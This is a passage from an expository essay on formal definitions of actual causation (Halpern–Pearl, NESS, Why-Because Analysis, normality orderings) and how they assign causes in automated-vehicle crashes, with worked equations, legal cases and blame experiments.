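In fact the first man loaded, the second did not fire, and the third did. The loading did not kill the prisoner, because nobody fired that gun. But the 2001 version allows W to contain both S and T, with S set to 1 and T set to 0. Then the prisoner dies if L is 1 and lives if L is 0, the safeguard is satisfied, and the definition counts the loading as a cause. In a vehicle accident, the equivalent of the loader might be a mechanic who installed bad software on a backup computer that never took over, while the main computer drove the car into a wall.

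The 2005 version fixes this problem by applying the safeguard to every part of the supposed change as well as to the whole. If we suppose only that the third man did not fire, and leave the second man as he was, then the gun is loaded but nobody fires. The prisoner lives, so loading the gun does not count as a cause of his death.

The repair had a side effect, which Halpern (2008) identified in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event. Halpern and Pearl believed this was also true of the 2005 definition, but it is not. In the counterexample, a candidate wins if Ann votes for her, or if Bob does and two scanners both record his vote. (The names are added here.) Ann can tamper with the scanners and would set both to zero if she did not vote for the candidate herself. Ann and Bob both vote for her. The two scanner readings together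 are a cause of the win, but neither is a cause alone, because if Ann withholds her vote, one correct reading cannot produce a win while the other scanner shows zero.

Other counterexamples were more serious. The philosopher Brad Weslake described a lamp with three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches agree. Suppose the first is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The first switch matches neither of the others and seems to have played no part. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, it is still a cause of the light, because if the second switch had been at 1, the lamp would have depended on the first. A car that acts when two of its three perception channels agree has the same structure, and an investigator would hardly want to list the outvoted channel among the causes of the car's action.

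All these troubles come from supposing things that did not happen. Halpern removed them in 2015 by forbidding such suppositions. The safeguard then became unnecessary, since a variable frozen at its actual value can't disturb anything while the candidate also has its actual value. The lamp, the loader and Billy all come out as intuition would have them. (The simpler definition also makes causes easier to compute, which matters for software that searches through vehicle recordings.)

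The drawback of the 2015 version is that an arsonist whose match alone would have burned the forest is only part of a cause. Halpern sees merit in both descriptions. The older versions call each arsonist a cause, as most people would, while the 2015 version distinguishes a fire that needed both matches from a fire that needed only one. Halpern also proved that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both older versions. Switching from an older version to the 2015 one can therefore remove items from an investigator's list of causes but never add any.

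Halpern's book *Actual Causality* has a section on using the 2001 version in place of the 2005 one. Adding a variable to the model for whether the second man fires a loaded gun corrects the 2001 version's error about the loader. That variable was 0, and returning it to 0 leaves the prisoner alive in the imagined situation, so the old safeguard now excludes the loading as a cause. Halpern acknowledges that no proof settles which version is right, and thinks the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

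### A brake command that never came, and brakes that would not have worked

Suppose an automated vehicle with no human at the controls approaches a pedestrian. Its perception software misses the pedestrian, so the computer sends no brake command. After the collision, investigators discover that a hydraulic fault had disabled the brakes an hour earlier. The car would have stopped in time if the computer had sent the command and the brakes had worked, but neither alone would have been enough.

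Let K = 1 if the computer sends a brake command, A = 1 if the brakes are able to work, and C = 1 if the car hits the pedestrian. Then

C = (NOT K) OR (NOT A)

and in this context K = 0 and A = 0. If the computer had sent the command, C would be 0 OR 1 = 1 because the brakes were dead. If the brakes had worked, C would be 1 OR 0 = 1 because no command came. Neither failure is a but-for cause. The software company can say that a perfect perception system would have made no difference, and the brake supplier can say the same of perfect brakes.

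Under the 2015 definition, an investigator who tests K may hold A fixed only at its actual value, 0, and with A = 0 the car crashes whatever the value of K. Changing A alone does not prevent the crash either. Setting both to 1 prevents it, because C = 0 OR 0 = 0, and no smaller change does, so the missing command and the dead brakes together are the cause.

The older versions let us suppose that the brakes worked (A = 1). The crash then happens if K = 0 but not if K = 1, so the outcome depends on the command. The safeguard also holds, because the car crashes when K = 0 whether A is 1 or 0. The missing command is therefore a cause by itself, and the same reasoning with A and K exchanged shows that the brake failure is too.

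Now add a variable F for "the brakes failed when commanded":

F = K AND (NOT A)
C = (NOT K) OR F

The car now crashes if the brakes get no command, or if they get one and fail to carry it out. C has the same value as before for every combination of K and A. F was 0 in this crash because the brakes got no command and so could not fail to carry one out.

That zero does the same work as Billy's miss. Set K to 1 and keep F at 0, and

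C = 0 OR 0 = 0

so the missing command alone is a cause under the 2015 definition. The dead brakes are not. With A set to 1, K is still 0 and the car still crashes, and freezing F at 0 changes nothing. They are not even part of a cause, because the missing command is sufficient without them and a pair would no longer be minimal.

The older versions give the same result here. To make the crash depend on the brakes, an investigator has to suppose that the computer sent the command, so that K = 1. The crash then happens only if the brakes are dead. But the safeguard requires the crash to still occur when F returns to its actual value. With A = 0, K = 1 and F = 0, C is 0 OR 0 = 0, so there is no crash and the dead brakes fail the test.

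| Test | Causes without F | Causes with F |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | none | none |
| 2001 version | missing command; dead brakes | missing command |
| 2005 version | missing command; dead brakes | missing command |
| 2015 version | the pair together | missing command |

Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same equations, where lightning corresponds to the missing command and a dropped match to the dead brakes. He considers it an advantage that the answer changes, because someone who adds such a variable to the model has shown an interest in whether the fire came about through the lightning.

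F helps the brake supplier's lawyer, but the software company's lawyer can likewise add a variable G for "working brakes got no command", where G = A AND (NOT K) and C = (NOT A) OR G. Like F, G was 0 in the crash. Holding G at 0 makes the dead brakes the sole cause under all three versions of the definition. F and G both describe the crash accurately, and the crash equation gives the right outcome with either, so choosing between them requires an argument outside the definition about which variables belong in the model.

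### The driver who never braked

Lawyers have argued over this pattern for decades, usually citing the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928). In the usual telling, a company rented out a car with defective brakes, the driver never tried to use them, and the car hit a pedestrian, but the court never found that the brakes were both defective and unused. Adams, the injured woman, sued the rental company, which had rented the car to Bertie Green. The evidence on whether the brakes were defective could not be reconciled, and some of it suggested that the driver had sped across a crowded crossing without touching the brakes. The trial judge refused to give the jury two instructions that fitted this version, and the Supreme Court of Alabama reversed the judgment and sent the case back for that reason.

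The law professor Richard Wright (2025) admits in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, that he and others described the case wrongly. The invented version is still the useful one. It has the same equation as the automated vehicle, with the driver's foot in place of the computer's command.

In *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, the philosopher Enno Fischer tries the variable F on the invented case and rejects it. One of his objections is that it is questionable to say that brakes fail only if someone presses the pedal. A car in a garage with a cut brake line has failed brakes. He also asks what mechanism could correspond to the arrow that runs directly from the driver's inaction to the collision. The driver's foot could affect what happened to the pedestrian only through the brakes, so an arrow that bypasses them represents nothing in the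 car. The Suzy and Billy case is different because it involves two actual rocks.

The second objection seems stronger, and it also applies to the automated vehicle. A brake command can prevent a collision only through the brakes. Unless the investigators find another way the command could prevent one, the model without F describes the car better, and the two failures still have the same causal status.

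### Wright's NESS test

Since 1985, Wright has defended a different test, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which builds on work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was, in the wording that Fischer quotes, "a necessary element of a set of antecedent actual conditions that was sufficient" for the result. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, insists that whether a condition was a cause is an empirical question, which courts should keep separate from how far someone ought to be liable.

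The test is weaker than but-for, because a cause has to be necessary only within some sufficient set, not in the whole situation. In the arsonists example, the first match, the dry wood and the oxygen were together sufficient for the fire, but the wood and oxygen alone were not, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause for the same reason. For the automated vehicle, one sufficient set contains the pedestrian's position, the car's speed and the missing command, and another contains the failed brakes instead of the missing command. Both failures are therefore causes, as they are under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

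Preemption is harder for Wright's test to handle. In one of his own examples, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, and the drinking alone would not be, so the test seems to count the poisoning as a cause even though the shot killed Victoria. Wright answers that the set of conditions is sufficient only if it also includes Victoria being alive when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern objects that if Victoria drank the poison, she was either alive when it took effect or already dead, and she dies in both cases, so the shorter set was already sufficient. He adds that if the set needs the extra condition, it may also need to specify that Victoria had no immunity to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote. Halpern traces the problem to the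 fact that Wright's test lacks a definition of "sufficient".

He defines a cause using structural equations. A set of events is sufficient if fixing those events produces the outcome in every context. It is strongly sufficient if this remains true when any other events that actually occurred are also fixed. An event is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual events that would not be strongly sufficient without it. In Victoria's case, the model needs a variable for whether she lives until the poison takes effect and then dies. That variable is 0 because she did not. Fixing it at 0 along with the poisoning no longer guarantees her death, so the poisoning is not a cause.

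For the automated vehicle, this formal NESS test gives the same answers as the 2001 and 2005 definitions. Without F, the missing command and the dead brakes each guarantee a crash no matter which other variables are held fixed, so each is a cause. With F in the model, dead brakes together with F = 0 no longer guarantee a crash, because C = 0 in a context where the computer sends the command. Only the missing command is then a cause.

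Halpern proved that causes in this sense are always single events, so the test, unlike the 2015 definition, never returns a pair. But if bad weather would have canceled an election, no set of votes is sufficient for victory in every context, so the victory has no cause under this definition. Halpern's remedy is to require sufficiency only in a range of contexts that someone has to choose.

### Which failure came first

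Wright argues that only one factor is the cause in the case of the unused brakes, but he has changed his mind about which. In 2011, according to Fischer, he held that braking is a process with stages. The foot presses the pedal, fluid carries the pressure to the wheels, and pads grip. The process stopped at the pedal and never reached the defective part, so the driver's omission was the cause. In 2022 Wright argued instead that the defect had already doomed the braking before the driver had any chance to use it, and that "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." On this view, the cause is the defective brakes rather than the driver's omission.

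The two arguments give reasons for preferring F or G, one based on the order of steps in a braking maneuver and the other on the order of calendar dates. Fischer thinks that neither order settles the matter. When a fielder catches a ball that a second fielder behind him would have caught, people readily say that the first fielder saved the window. They are reluctant to say so if there is a brick wall behind him instead, since the window was never in danger. Dead brakes are like the wall. Fischer adds that it would be just as strange to say that the wall saved the window because it was there first, when the ball never reached it.

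Fischer's own proposal is more useful to an investigator. If a model treats two failures alike, anyone who claims that only one of them was the cause has to find a fact that breaks the symmetry, and can use the model to work out where to look. His example is a driver who could have steered around the pedestrian. Similarly, if the automated vehicle's computer would have swerved on seeing the pedestrian, its failure to do anything is a but-for cause, whatever the state of the brakes. Under the 2015 definition, the dead brakes then don't count as a cause at all. They still do under the older versions, which allow one to suppose that the computer had commanded braking instead of swerving.

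One failure may also have caused the other. Fischer mentions a driver who doesn't brake because he has just learned that the brakes are faulty. In the automated vehicle, the perception software might have detected the pedestrian after all, while a self-test had found the hydraulic fault and made the computer stop sending brake commands. K would then depend on A, repairing the brakes would have restored the command as well, and the faulty brakes would be a but-for cause. The vehicle's log should show whether this happened.

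Warnings can produce the same kind of link. In a case that Fischer takes from another legal scholar, a painter throws a spray can into the trash without reading its label, which has no warning about fire. The can explodes when someone burns the trash. In a simple model, the missing warning and the unread label have equal standing as causes, but most people who heard the story ranked the failure to warn first. Fischer suggests that a conspicuous warning might have caught the painter's eye, in which case the label's content also influenced whether the painter read it. The same problem arises when the supervisor of a test vehicle isn't looking at the dashboard. The lack of a symbol on the display may then make no difference, but the lack of an alarm sound probably does.

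Wright compares the unused brakes with a 2025 verdict in Florida, where a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a fatal crash. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through a stop sign. By Wright's account, Tesla's design neither made sure that he watched the road nor ensured that the car would brake before a collision, since pressing the accelerator overrode the automatic braking. Wright thinks that the jury was right to find two causes. An attentive driver would have stopped the car, assuming he had enough time, and so would a car that insisted on stopping for an obstruction, so each omission passes the but-for test. (He adds that the failure to keep the driver's eyes on the road passes only if a driver who was looking would also have reacted in time.)

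The two cases differ in how the defenses are arranged. In Florida there were two ways of stopping the car, either of which would have been enough, so the crash required both to fail. The same equation describes the test vehicle with a safety driver, and the but-for test works well for it. In the case of the unused brakes, there was one way of stopping the car, which required two things to go right, and both went wrong. Crashes therefore become hard to analyze when a single defense has broken in more than one place, not merely because a vehicle has backups.

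### Why-Because Analysis

Accident investigators had a counterfactual method before any of the three definitions appeared. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University in Germany, developed Why-Because Analysis with colleagues in the 1990s and first applied it to aircraft accidents. Its test for causation comes from David Lewis. Analysts list the relevant facts, including things that failed to happen, and put the accident at the top of a graph. They apply the but-for test to each pair of facts, and if one passes as a cause of the other, they call it a "necessary causal factor" and draw an arrow. They then check whether each fact's factors were together enough to bring it about. If not, something is missing and they go back to the evidence. They repeat this downward until they reach facts they see no reason to explain.

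In 1993, for example, a Lufthansa Airbus ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an earth bank, killing two people. The late operation of the aircraft's braking devices passes the test as a factor in the overrun. The earth bank passes as a factor in the impact, because without it this impact would not have happened. An investigator who thinks only of pilots and machinery could easily leave out the bank, and the completeness check is meant to catch such omissions.

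Unlike a fault tree, a finished graph contains only what happened. It has no OR gates, because each arrow stands for a factor without which the next fact would not have occurred. This keeps the graph readable, but long chains need care, because an arrow at every step does not guarantee that the first fact caused the last. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a patient whom a doctor treats on Monday. Tuesday's doctor therefore gives him nothing, which saves his life because two doses would kill him. Each step passes the counterfactual test, but Monday's treatment did not save his life. Without it, Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he would have recovered a little later.

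Preemption causes less trouble for the method than overdetermination does, because the fact at the top of the graph is usually a particular collision. If the first of two cars hits the pedestrian, the analyst asks why that car hit him, and what the second car would have done is irrelevant. For overdetermination, suppose an automated vehicle hits a pedestrian when its computer has sent no braking command and its brakes have also failed. Three factors of the collision pass the counterfactual test: the pedestrian was in the car's path, the car was moving fast, and it did not brake. The analyst then looks for the factors of the failure to brake. The car still would not have braked if only the command had been sent or only the brakes had worked, so the analyst draws no arrow from either the missing command or the failed brakes. The completeness check does show that something is wrong, because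 the failure to brake has no factors, but the counterfactual test has already excluded the two facts that belong there.

Describing the outcome more precisely sometimes helps identify a cause, but only of that more precise outcome. Halpern and Pearl discuss heavy April rain that kept a forest from burning in May, so that it burned in June instead. The rain was a cause of the forest's burning in June rather than May, but hardly of its burning down. A more precise description doesn't help with the unused brakes. Because the brakes didn't work, a command to brake would have added a line to the log without changing the impact.

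The analyst can also add a combined fact, but its wording determines whether it passes the test. "The command was missing and the brakes were broken" fails because correcting either failure alone would make it false, but the car would still not have braked. "The command was missing or the brakes were broken" passes because it is false only when both failures are corrected. This is close to the 2015 definition, in which the crash is also avoided by changing both variables at once. Under that definition, though, both failures are parts of the cause, while the combined fact would still be true if the brakes had worked.

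## How the chosen model and the standard of normal behaviour change the answer

An analyst can change the result of Why-Because Analysis by rewording one fact, and an expert can change the verdict on unused brakes by adding one variable. The general objection is that the Halpern–Pearl definition establishes only that an event is a cause in a model somebody chose, so a manufacturer who dislikes the verdict can look for an expert with a different model.

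Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, concede that what counts as a cause depends partly on the model. Asked what caused a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer may name the bad road design, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. All four can be right, each in a model with suitable variables. But the modeler chooses only the variables and the values they can take. The world then determines which equations are correct, and anyone can in principle check them by intervening. For example, the modeler cannot choose whether sound brakes would have stopped the car.

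### Reasonable variables

No single list of variables is the correct one, but Halpern and Hitchcock give reasons to reject some lists. A model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which event actually caused the outcome. If two people shot at a victim from different sides, the side on which the bullet entered can serve as this variable. Paint on a pedestrian's coat might serve the same purpose when either of two cars may have hit him.

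A variable also needs enough values to distinguish actions that have different effects. In one of their examples, a homeowner's stuck front door opens only to a hard push, but any push sets off the alarm. If the variable's only values are "hard push" and "no hard push", the model can't distinguish a light push, which sets off the alarm, from no push, which doesn't. The variable therefore needs three values. A brake pedal would also need three if a light touch switched the driver assistance off and only a firm press stopped the car.

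The values of one variable must exclude each other, and different variables must be logically independent. If a model uses a single variable for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's or Billy's, it leaves out the possibility that neither did, and Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. "The car braked" and "the car braked hard" can't be separate variables, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false. The variable for brakes that "failed when commanded" may break the same rule, if the phrase only means that braking was commanded and the brakes were dead.

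A variable can also presuppose something. A variable for whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on has no value if Jones was never born, so in a model that contains it, his birth can't be a cause of his death. For the same reason, an investigator who asks why a car hit a pedestrian instead of stopping doesn't need to list the building of the car among the causes.

These rules exclude bad models, but several good ones usually remain.

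### How an added variable reverses the verdict

In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) asks what happens when a modeler adds detail to a model without contradicting it. Halpern calls such an addition conservative, meaning that the old variables still affect one another as before, whatever values they are set to.

Suppose an automated car stops for a pedestrian in the ordinary way. Its backup braking system is on throughout but is never needed. Let P = 1 if the pedestrian is safe and B = 1 if the backup is on. In a model with only these two variables, P is 1 whatever B is, so the backup is not a cause of the pedestrian's safety.

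An investigator can add M for "the main brakes work", with P = M OR B. The 2005 definition allows the investigator to suppose that the main brakes failed. The pedestrian's safety then depends on the backup, so "the backup was on" becomes a cause. Adding E for "the backup engages", with E = B AND (NOT M) and P = M OR E, reverses this result. E was 0, and if it is set back to 0, the supposed failure of the main brakes would have killed the pedestrian even with the backup on. This violates the definition's safeguard, so the backup is no longer a cause. The investigator might then add S for "the steering works", because the backup could also have dealt with a steering failure.

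| Variables besides P | Equation for P | Is "the backup was on" a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| B | P = 1 | no |
| B, M | P = M OR B | yes |
| B, M, E | P = M OR E | no |
| B, M, E, S | P = (M OR E) AND (S OR B) | yes |

Each row is a conservative extension of the one above. Halpern proves that the answer can alternate forever in such a sequence. He calls this disconcerting but doubts that it matters much in practice, because people who examine a bottle or a car more closely soon run out of features that make a difference.

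Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers it an advantage that causal judgments depend on a model. This dependence moves the dispute to "the right arena", where the parties argue about which model better represents the relevant part of the world, as lawyers do anyway. For many crashes this is a good reply. If the parties disagree about whether a car's computer could have steered around a pedestrian, they disagree about an equation in the model, and engineers can test it.

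The reply doesn't help when both sides accept the model. In a review of Halpern's *Actual Causality*, the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader and an obedient henchman who shoot an enemy at the same moment. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does, and either shot would kill. With GS and HS for the two shots and ED for the death,

HS = GS
ED = GS OR HS

Under the 2015 definition, the leader's shot is a but-for cause, since without it neither man shoots. The henchman's shot is not even part of a cause, because removing it alone leaves the enemy dead and the pair of shots is not minimal. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. Nobody disputes the model's equations, so the disagreement is about the definition. The 2005 version counts the henchman's shot as a cause, since it allows one to suppose that he shot and the leader did not.

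Rosenberg and Glymour accept the same answer for machines. If one stuck component makes a second one misbehave, a mechanic should replace the first. A test vehicle's crash can involve both situations. A second controller that copies the first is like the second component, while a safety driver who obeys a bad instruction is more like the henchman.

### Two stories with the same equations

A second difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the variables. The equation P = M OR B has the same form as the equation for the forest fire with two arsonists. Most people would call each arsonist a cause of the fire, but few would say that an idle backup saved the pedestrian. A definition that uses only the equations and the facts has to give the same answer in both cases.

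The standard example in the literature has a bodyguard in place of the backup. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. The bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival, but under the 2005 definition it did, because it would have made the difference if the assassin had used the poison.

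In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) add an ordering of possible worlds by normality. A world is a complete list of values for the inside variables, and it need not obey the equations. One world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical values. If each world is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. To show that an event is a cause, an investigator points to a world in which the event and the outcome are both absent. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a *witness* and admit only witnesses at least as normal as the actual world.

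In the coffee story, poison and antidote are both untypical. The worlds to compare are

actual world: no poison, antidote, victim survives
witness: poison, no antidote, victim dies

The actual world and the witness each contain a different untypical feature, so their normality can't be compared. The witness is therefore inadmissible, and the antidote is not a cause. For the arsonists, the actual world has two lit matches and the witness has none. Lit matches are untypical in a forest, so the witness is more normal and each match is a cause. The two stories have the same equations, but the normality ordering distinguishes them. The ordering also rules out the idle backup as a cause, because its witness is a world where the brakes have failed and the backup is off.

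(Incomparability matters here. In their 2010 chapter, Halpern and Hitchcock gave each world a number instead: 0 if the coffee contains neither substance, 1 if it contains one, and 2 if it contains both. They concluded that the antidote was not a cause. But on those numbers the actual world and the witness tie at 1, and their rule admits a tie.)

Adding a variable for "the antidote neutralized poison" would also solve the problem, and Halpern finds that solution arguably better. Blanchard and Schaffer used such examples to argue that causal models never need normality. Halpern disagrees, partly because nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality, and partly because people seem to use it.

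Evidence that the standard of normal behaviour changes the answer comes from experiments such as one by Knobe and Fraser, which *Graded Causation and Defaults* describes. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to take down an important message. Both acts pass the but-for test. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant at −1.2.

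Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant had done nothing different, so people seem to judge causes partly by comparing them.

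Halpern and Hitchcock therefore also use the ordering to grade causes by comparing the most normal witness for each. A world in which the professor leaves the pens alone is more normal than one in which the assistant does, so the professor's act is the better cause. Grading explains why people say a match caused a fire without mentioning the oxygen, except perhaps in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen.

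### The many things that nobody did

Some such selection is necessary because a crash usually depends on countless omissions, such as the driver not braking and a passing cyclist not running into the road to warn the pedestrian.

Halpern and Hitchcock show how an ordering can sort omissions with a hospital of 100 doctors. Billy is ill, and only the first doctor is assigned to treat him. She forgets, nobody else steps in, and Billy is still sick the next day. Any of the 100 could have cured him, so all 100 omissions pass the but-for test. The worlds get these ranks, where a lower number means more normal:

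- 0: no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him
- 1: one doctor is assigned and treats him
- 2: one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (what happened)
- 3: one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him

The witness for the first doctor's omission has rank 1, which is more normal than what happened, so her omission is a cause. The witness for any other doctor's omission has rank 3, which is less normal than what happened, so the other 99 omissions are not causes. If a company has 100 remote operators who could each have stopped a car, and it assigned one of them to watch the car, the same ranking makes only that operator's omission a cause.

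However, the ordering depends on a view about omissions, and philosophers hold at least four. *Graded Causation and Defaults* illustrates them with flowers that die in hot weather when a neighbor doesn't water them. Some philosophers hold that omissions are never causes, which amounts to treating inaction as always more normal than action. Others count every omission as a cause, including those of neighbors whom nobody had asked to water the flowers. A third group gives omissions a lesser status than the heat. A fourth holds that whether the omission is a cause depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water the flowers.

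The fourth view suits crash investigation best. The first requires a clear line between doing and not doing, and there is no such line for a car, because software that "fails to brake" also keeps the motor running. Duties are easier to establish, at least for people, since someone assigned the operator to the car.

### What the ordering costs

Taking normality into account can also stop the reversals. Under Halpern's condition, a world doesn't count as at least as normal as the actual one if an added variable takes a value in it other than the one its equation gives in that context. Adding variables can then make a cause stop being one, but it can't turn a single event that isn't a cause into one. For the idle backup, the answer in every row of the table becomes "no", because the "yes" answers relied on a failure of the brakes or steering.

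Halpern admits that the condition is strong, since it treats what actually happened as normal with respect to the new variables. In a crash investigation, the new variable often represents something that was wrong. Suppose that the backup was off when a car crashed, and that switching it on would have made no difference. Investigators then discover that it would have made no difference because mud covered its camera. A clean camera is more normal than a muddy one, so they may now consider a case in which the camera was clean. In that case, switching the backup on would have prevented the crash, so "the backup was off" becomes a cause under the 2005 definition. That seems acceptable, because discovering a fault should be able to change a verdict.

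The theorem concerns the 2005 definition. Combined with the 2015 definition, the requirement of a normal witness causes trouble, as Rosenberg and Glymour point out. The only witness for Suzy's throw is then the world in which Billy throws, nothing is in the way, and he misses. Billy never misses, so this world is surely less normal than what happened. But if it is inadmissible, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself, and the cause is the pair of throws. Halpern replies that the world "does not seem so abnormal", which Rosenberg and Glymour regard as assuming what he needs. (The 2005 definition avoids the trouble, since it can use the world in which neither child throws.)

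Rosenberg and Glymour also object that the strict rule can keep ordinary behavior from counting as a cause. A gardener waters her plants as always and they live, but a world in which she neglects them is less normal, so the rule does not count her watering as a cause of their survival. Halpern offers further versions, which grade causes, compare probabilities or count the changes needed to reach a witness. Rosenberg and Glymour find that each revision fails on cases that an earlier version handled, and that every version with normality fails on Suzy and Billy.

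They are right about normality as a filter, but their case against using it to grade causes is weaker. They argue that the most normal world with an unbroken bottle is the one in which neither child throws, which again points to the pair of throws. But under the plain 2015 definition the pair isn't minimal, so it isn't on the list of causes, and ranking the list can't remove Suzy's throw from it. So an investigator can find the causes with the plain definition first and rank them afterward. This gives up the protection against reversals but separates the question of what happened from the question of what was normal.

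### What is normal for a machine

An investigator needs a standard of normal behaviour to rank causes. Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds: what happens most often, what morality requires, what an institution's rules prescribe, and how a part such as a heart or a spark plug is supposed to work. These standards can conflict. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) finds Halpern and Hitchcock's representation of normality inadequate and introduces a separate notion of norms for the prescriptive kind. At least three standards are available for an automated vehicle.

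One standard of normal behaviour is each component's specification. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a seat belt that breaks in a fatal accident. If the belt was weaker than the law requires, it can count as a cause of the death. If it met the legal standard and broke under extreme force, people will blame the circumstances instead. A specification is precise, and investigators can test a part against it. But the manufacturer often writes it, and investigators can't use it to find hazards that arise while every part works as designed. For example, a detector can meet its specification and still miss people in wheelchairs.

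Another standard is statistical: how the fleet usually behaves. Investigators may be able to get this from the company's records within minutes. The standard suits human drivers better than machines, because most drivers don't share any one person's bad habit. Cars that run the same software make the same mistakes, so the worst defects can also be the most common, and this standard would then count them as normal. A software update can also change what is normal overnight.

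The third standard is a careful and competent human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as such drivers. This requirement covers vehicles in general, so an investigator who applies it to a single crash is extending it beyond its original purpose. The standard resembles the "reasonable person" of tort law, and the manufacturer can't lower it. But it is little help in judging individual parts, and a machine that reacts as slowly as a person may count as normal under it.

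An invented crash shows how far the three can diverge. An automated car is passing a stopped bus at 14 meters per second (about 50 km/h), where the limit is 60 km/h. A pedestrian steps out from in front of the bus, 22 meters ahead. The car takes 0.6 seconds to start braking and then slows by 7 meters per second every second, so it needs

14 × 0.6 + 14² / (2 × 7) = 8.4 + 14 = 22.4 meters

and hits him. Investigators find three things:

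- The specification allows 0.5 seconds for the brakes to respond. Every car in the fleet has the same valves and takes 0.6.
- The fleet nearly always uses the outer lane on this street. This car was in the lane next to the bus, which the specification permits and many careful drivers would use. The pedestrian never reached the outer lane.
- The specification permits any speed up to the limit, and the whole fleet passes stopped buses at 14 meters per second. A careful driver would have slowed to about 8.

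The car's response time, lane and speed are each a but-for cause. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the car would have stopped in 21 meters. In the outer lane, it would have missed him. At 8 meters per second, it would have stopped in 9.4 meters, and even a human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have stopped in 16.6 meters.

| Cause | By the specification | By the fleet's behavior | By a careful human driver |
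|---|---|---|---|
| Slow brakes | abnormal | normal | normal |
| Inner lane | normal | abnormal | normal |
| Speed past the bus | normal | normal | abnormal |

Under each standard, a different cause ranks first. The valve supplier, whoever planned the route and the developers of the driving software would each prefer a standard that clears them, and could argue for it without disputing any of the equations.

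*Graded Causation and Defaults* answers the worry that such choices make causation subjective by arguing that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity" and that the equations are the objective part. This is easier to accept when the choices only change how causes are ranked than when they leave some causes out. If a report on this crash named all three causes and stated the standard behind any ranking, readers could disagree with the ranking and still use the findings.

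### How people judge human and automated drivers

Jurors and newspaper readers don't state their standard, so researchers have to infer it from their judgments. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants in the United States short scenarios in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver meant to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them.

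In one kind of story, the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly steers into the pedestrian. It made little difference whether the standby driver was a machine or a human. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that wrongly took over from a human scored 84, and a human who wrongly took over from a machine scored 87. The main drivers, who had done nothing wrong, scored 19 and 16.

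In the other kind, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to step in. Both have erred, and each error is a but-for cause. These were the average ratings in the first study:

| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | human | 74 | 74 |
| human | machine | 78 | 53 |
| machine | human | 57 | 73 |
| machine | machine | 68 | 69 |

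People blamed a machine that shared control with a human less than they blamed the human, whether the machine was driving or on standby. They also blamed it less than a machine that made the same mistake while sharing control with another machine. The second study, with 779 participants, compared shared control with cars that had a single driver. A fully automated car that failed to swerve scored 76, compared with 60 for a machine with a human on standby and 49 for a machine on standby.

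The data don't support the obvious explanation in terms of normality, which is that people expect less of machines and so find a machine's failure less abnormal. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, both before and after reading about the accident, and the competence ratings did not account for the difference in blame. Awad and colleagues leave the reason for the difference open.

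Whether the driver was a human or a machine had no significant effect in a third study, in which 973 participants read about drivers who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. This may be because it was unclear what would count as an error.

Some of the ratings don't fit any structural causal model. The occupant of the fully automated car had no control over it, so no action of theirs while riding could have changed the outcome. Participants still gave the occupant 33 points when the car failed to swerve. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see a passenger as accepting some responsibility by getting in. Participants also gave similar answers about cause and blame, so a high rating for "caused the death" may partly express disapproval.

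Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when a car's human driver and its automated system both err, and they compare their results with the reaction to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Neither the Autopilot system nor the driver braked for a truck, and the press focused on a rumor that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which investigators found no evidence. One crash is weak support for a prediction about juries, and the study's participants were paid online workers who read brief stories in 2017, when hardly any of them could have ridden in a driverless car.

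## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe as a problem of actual causation

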